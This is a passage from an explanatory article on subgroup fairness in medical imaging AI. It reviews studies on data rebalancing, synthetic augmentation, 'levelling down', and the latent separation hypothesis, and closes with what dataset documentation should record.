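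The remedy therefore worked best for a developer who already had plenty of data. Even then, the worst subgroup's score stayed far below the average. The artificial images changed both the size and the mix of the training set, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from balance.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* makes a theoretical case for choosing the number of artificial examples separately for each combination of group and label, and notes that the best numbers may differ. In *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, Kumar and Rose (2026) compared adding synthetic records with repeating or reweighting real ones in models that predict which heart-failure patients will die in hospital. The effect on fairness depended on the model's design and on how closely the patients it was used on resembled those in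 the training data. They also warn that synthetic data may reproduce chance features of a small subgroup. If three of the 16 darker-skinned cancer patients happened to have a ruler in their photographs, a generator might add rulers to more than a hundred artificial photographs.

### Gaps that remain with balanced data

Some gaps persist even when every group has the same number of records. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) started with brain scans of 573 people. They removed people at random until every five-year age band had as many women as men, both among healthy people and among those with Alzheimer's, which left 432 people. They repeated the selection ten times and trained five models on each version.

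The models detected 83.8% of women with the disease but only 71.1% of men. They correctly cleared 91.4% of healthy women and 87.0% of healthy men. AUC was 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men, so a separate threshold for men could not have brought their results up to the women's.

Differences in disease severity don't seem to explain the gap, since women and men scored similarly on three clinical measures. The brain regions that influenced the models varied more among men, which may mean the signs of the disease are less uniform in men. Klingenberg and colleagues considered training separate models for each sex, but accuracy dropped sharply when they halved the dataset. Each test set included only about nine women and nine men with Alzheimer's, and the data for the 50 models included many of the same people, so the results are probably less certain than the significance tests indicate.

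*Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias* (Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues, 2020) reports an even larger gap in a model that detects melanoma. The training set was almost balanced by sex, with 886 images from men and 858 from women, but AUC was 0.76 for men and 0.90 for women. The model did worse on the larger age group, with an AUC of 0.76 for patients under 60 (1,087 training images) and 0.84 for older patients (657 images).

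They suggest that sex and age affect how hard a lesion is to diagnose, and note that men and women tend to have different types of melanoma. But the paper gives only one result for each version of the model. Raumanns and colleagues later used a larger set of images from the same archive and found that results after balanced training were about equal for men and women. The 14-point gap may therefore have been partly chance, or specific to the smaller dataset.

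A much larger study also found that performance did not follow the number of training cases in each group, though its models predicted demographics rather than diagnoses. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained models to predict patients' sex, age group and race from 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue. The models identified Black patients more reliably than white patients, although white patients supplied more of the training cases. They also did better on the youngest and oldest age groups than on the larger groups in between. The youngest and oldest groups may be easier to recognise because each has a neighbouring group on only one side.

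Balancing the groups in the training data slightly lowered the average AUC, by 0.006 for sex, 0.007 for age and 0.018 for race. This is evidence that some groups are easier to recognise than others, regardless of how many examples of each are in the training data. It doesn't show that balancing would have as small an effect on a model that detects cancer.

### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

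A gap can shrink because the worse-served group improves or because the better-served group declines. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second case "levelling down" if the decline serves only to make the groups equal, and points out that it doesn't directly benefit the worse-served group.

Abbasi-Sureshjani and colleagues tried to close the AUC gap between men and women with a training method that penalises a model for internal features that reveal the patient's sex. The gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.05, but only because AUC fell more for women (from 0.90 to 0.78) than for men (from 0.76 to 0.73). A clinic that compared the two models by the gap alone would choose the one that performed worse for both sexes.

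Levelling down was common in the comparison by Tan, Hu and Zhang. Across all 13 methods, results worsened for both groups in 39 of the 90 combinations of method and dataset, and improved for both in 29. The gap between groups isn't enough to tell which of these happened. On Fitzpatrick17k, resampling widened the AUC gap between lighter and darker skin from 0.029 to 0.036, even though results improved for both groups. On HAM10000, it narrowed the gap between age groups from 0.041 to 0.035, but the worse-served group gained only about 0.001.

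Not every loss to an advantaged group is levelling down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examines how mitigation methods change the share of deserving people who receive a favourable outcome. Depending on the method, that share rose substantially for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks, and fell substantially for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%. If a bank has money for only 100 loans, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another. Diagnoses aren't limited in this way, so detecting more cancers in men doesn't require missing more in women.

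Some training methods leave the data skewed and aim for equal predictions instead. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) sort a model's internal features into those that reveal a person's group and those that don't, and use only the second set for the final prediction. They tested the method on celebrity photographs that annotators had labelled "attractive" or not. The "attractive" label was 40 percentage points more common for one sex than the other, and ordinary training widened the gap to 52.8 points in the model's predictions. The new method cut the gap to 18.3 points, but a measure of accuracy fell from 84.5 to 80.4.

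Some loss of measured accuracy was unavoidable. If the labels differ by 40 points between the sexes and the predictions by only 18.3, the error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 21.7%. That loss may be acceptable when the labels record annotators' tastes, but it would be dangerous for a disease that really is more common in one sex, because the model could predict it at equal rates only by missing real cases or raising false alarms.

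### When does the mix matter?

Developers can't tell in advance from these mixed results whether a new mix will help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict this. They trained models on random samples of several datasets, then trained them further on 11 allocations with the same total number of examples, in which a subgroup's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They ran each allocation nine times, using three starting models and three selections of data.

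They summarised each result as a slope. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a subgroup rises by 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of them for further training of the whole model, averaged over the two subgroups of each attribute:

| Attribute | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, or mention of gender | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
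| Race, or mention of race | −0.003 | – | 0.037 |
| Age | 0.009 | 0.049 | – |
| Mention of sexual orientation | – | – | 0.094 |
| Front or side view | 0.034 | – | – |
| Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | – | – |
| Source collection | – | 0.129 | – |
| Random halves | 0.000 | −0.010 | 0.008 |

The random halves show how large a slope can be by chance. By that standard, the sex mix hardly affected the chest X-ray models, but it did affect the skin models.

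Even the models with a 0% allocation had learned from the missing subgroup in their first round of training. That round used 33,237 chest X-rays but only 2,000 skin images, which may partly explain why the skin models were more sensitive. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the mix had much larger effects. The small slope for sex is therefore compatible with Larrazabal and colleagues' finding that models trained on X-rays of one sex do worse on the other.

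The researchers then tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit from more data: the group was rare in the original training data, the model initially did badly on it, or its labels were very unequal. None fitted all three datasets. For instance, X-rays showing support devices such as tubes made up only about a fifth of the original data, but results for them did not improve when their share rose. The explanations are better described as unreliable than wrong, because two of them fitted the online comments very well, with correlations of 0.93 for initial performance and −0.95 for unequal labels.

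Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. Before its final step, a model converts each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The hypothesis is that the mix of subgroups in the training data matters if the model represents images with the same label differently depending on their subgroup.

For example, in a simple test, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to decide whether each digit was odd or even. The model represented red and green digits similarly, and training on one colour was enough for both. Its representations of digits below five and digits five and above differed more, and accuracy on either group fell sharply when that group's share of the training data shrank.

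### Measuring separation

To measure how differently a model represents two groups, Alloula and colleagues use the total variation distance. Suppose one number in the representation can be low, medium or high, with these invented shares among people with cancer:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Men | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Difference | 10 points | 0 points | 10 points |

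The distance is half the sum of the differences, or 0.1. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 1 if they didn't overlap. Comparing only people with the same label prevents a difference in disease rates from counting as separation.

The researchers proved a limit on how much the mix can matter. Suppose a developer trains the final step of a model on two different mixes and leaves the representations unchanged. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then:

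change in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on people with the disease and the accuracy on people without it. The model's final step classifies certain representations as cancer and the rest as harmless. If women's representations differ from everyone's by at most ε, the model's accuracy on women can differ from its overall accuracy by at most ε. Since this is true of both versions of the model, accuracy on women can change between them by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

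If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes from 0.80 to 0.81, accuracy on women can change by at most 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. If ε is 0.4, the limit is 0.81, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem can therefore show that a new mix won't matter much, but not that it will.

Most of the limits that Alloula and colleagues calculated were between 0 and 0.25, while the slopes they observed when retraining only the final step were no higher than 0.02. For the skin images, the limits were above 0.5, too high to be of much use. With a test set of only 1,000 images, even random halves seemed to be more than 0.25 apart. The researchers measured the distance separately for each number in the representation and averaged the results. The theorem uses the distance for all the numbers together, which can be larger, so the calculated limits are estimates, not guarantees.

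The stronger evidence is that, across attributes, larger distances went with greater sensitivity to the mix. This was also true when the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch. In another experiment, they penalised separation during the first round of training. The average change in subgroup accuracy across mixes fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. This 5.7-point loss was far larger than any loss caused by the mix itself.

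The hypothesis also held for two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both models, representations of X-rays differed more between views or procedures than between men and women. Balancing the data by view or procedure during further training raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race did little. Fluid around the lungs looks different from the front and from the side, so a model needs examples of both.

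Alloula and colleagues list several limits. They split every attribute into two groups, such as white and non-white, so a result for race doesn't rule out an effect for Asian patients alone. Many effects were modest, and the method doesn't identify the best mix of groups. The experiments also kept the total amount of training data fixed, so they didn't test what happens when a developer adds data. The researchers warn that someone could misuse the findings to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups. Such misuse would be easiest for the smallest groups, because nobody can measure separation reliably from 16 cancers.

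### What a record needs for choosing a remedy

Rebalancing starts with the joint table of subgroup by label, because adding 800 darker-skinned people without cancer to the invented dataset would double that group but leave it with the same 16 cancers.

Developers need a separate table of this kind for the data they use to choose between versions of a model. Idrissi and colleagues found that accuracy for the worst-performing group fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, when they chose versions by average accuracy instead of by results for each group. A team that can record skin tone for only some photographs should therefore start with the ones in that set.

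The record should also break the counts down by hospital, camera and type of image. If 14 of the 16 cancers in darker skin were photographed with one hospital's old camera, repeating those images would mostly teach the model to recognise the camera. The breakdown and each subgroup's disease rate at each hospital would also help a developer judge whether another hospital's data are suitable to add. To convert scores back into probabilities after balancing, the developer also needs the disease rates in the reference population.

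Whether rebalancing helps also depends on how the dataset's makers determined people's groups. In the experiment on "attractive" labels, Shkabrii and colleagues found that their method still worked fairly well when 30% of the group labels were missing, with a difference of 28.0 points between the sexes, but the benefit disappeared when 30% were wrong. At least for that method, leaving a doubtful group label blank is better than guessing.

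Developers cannot tell from these fields alone whether more data will help, but they can get some indication from a small experiment. They can remove half of a group's training records at random, retrain the model several times and compare the results for that group with those from the full dataset. If the results hardly change, adding more records of the same kind will probably not help much either, and it makes more sense to check the labels, the image quality or the threshold.

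Finally, the record should mark repeated and artificial examples and keep the counts from before any rebalancing. Otherwise, someone who receives a dataset with 16 real examples of cancer in darker skin and 704 generated ones could think all 720 are real.
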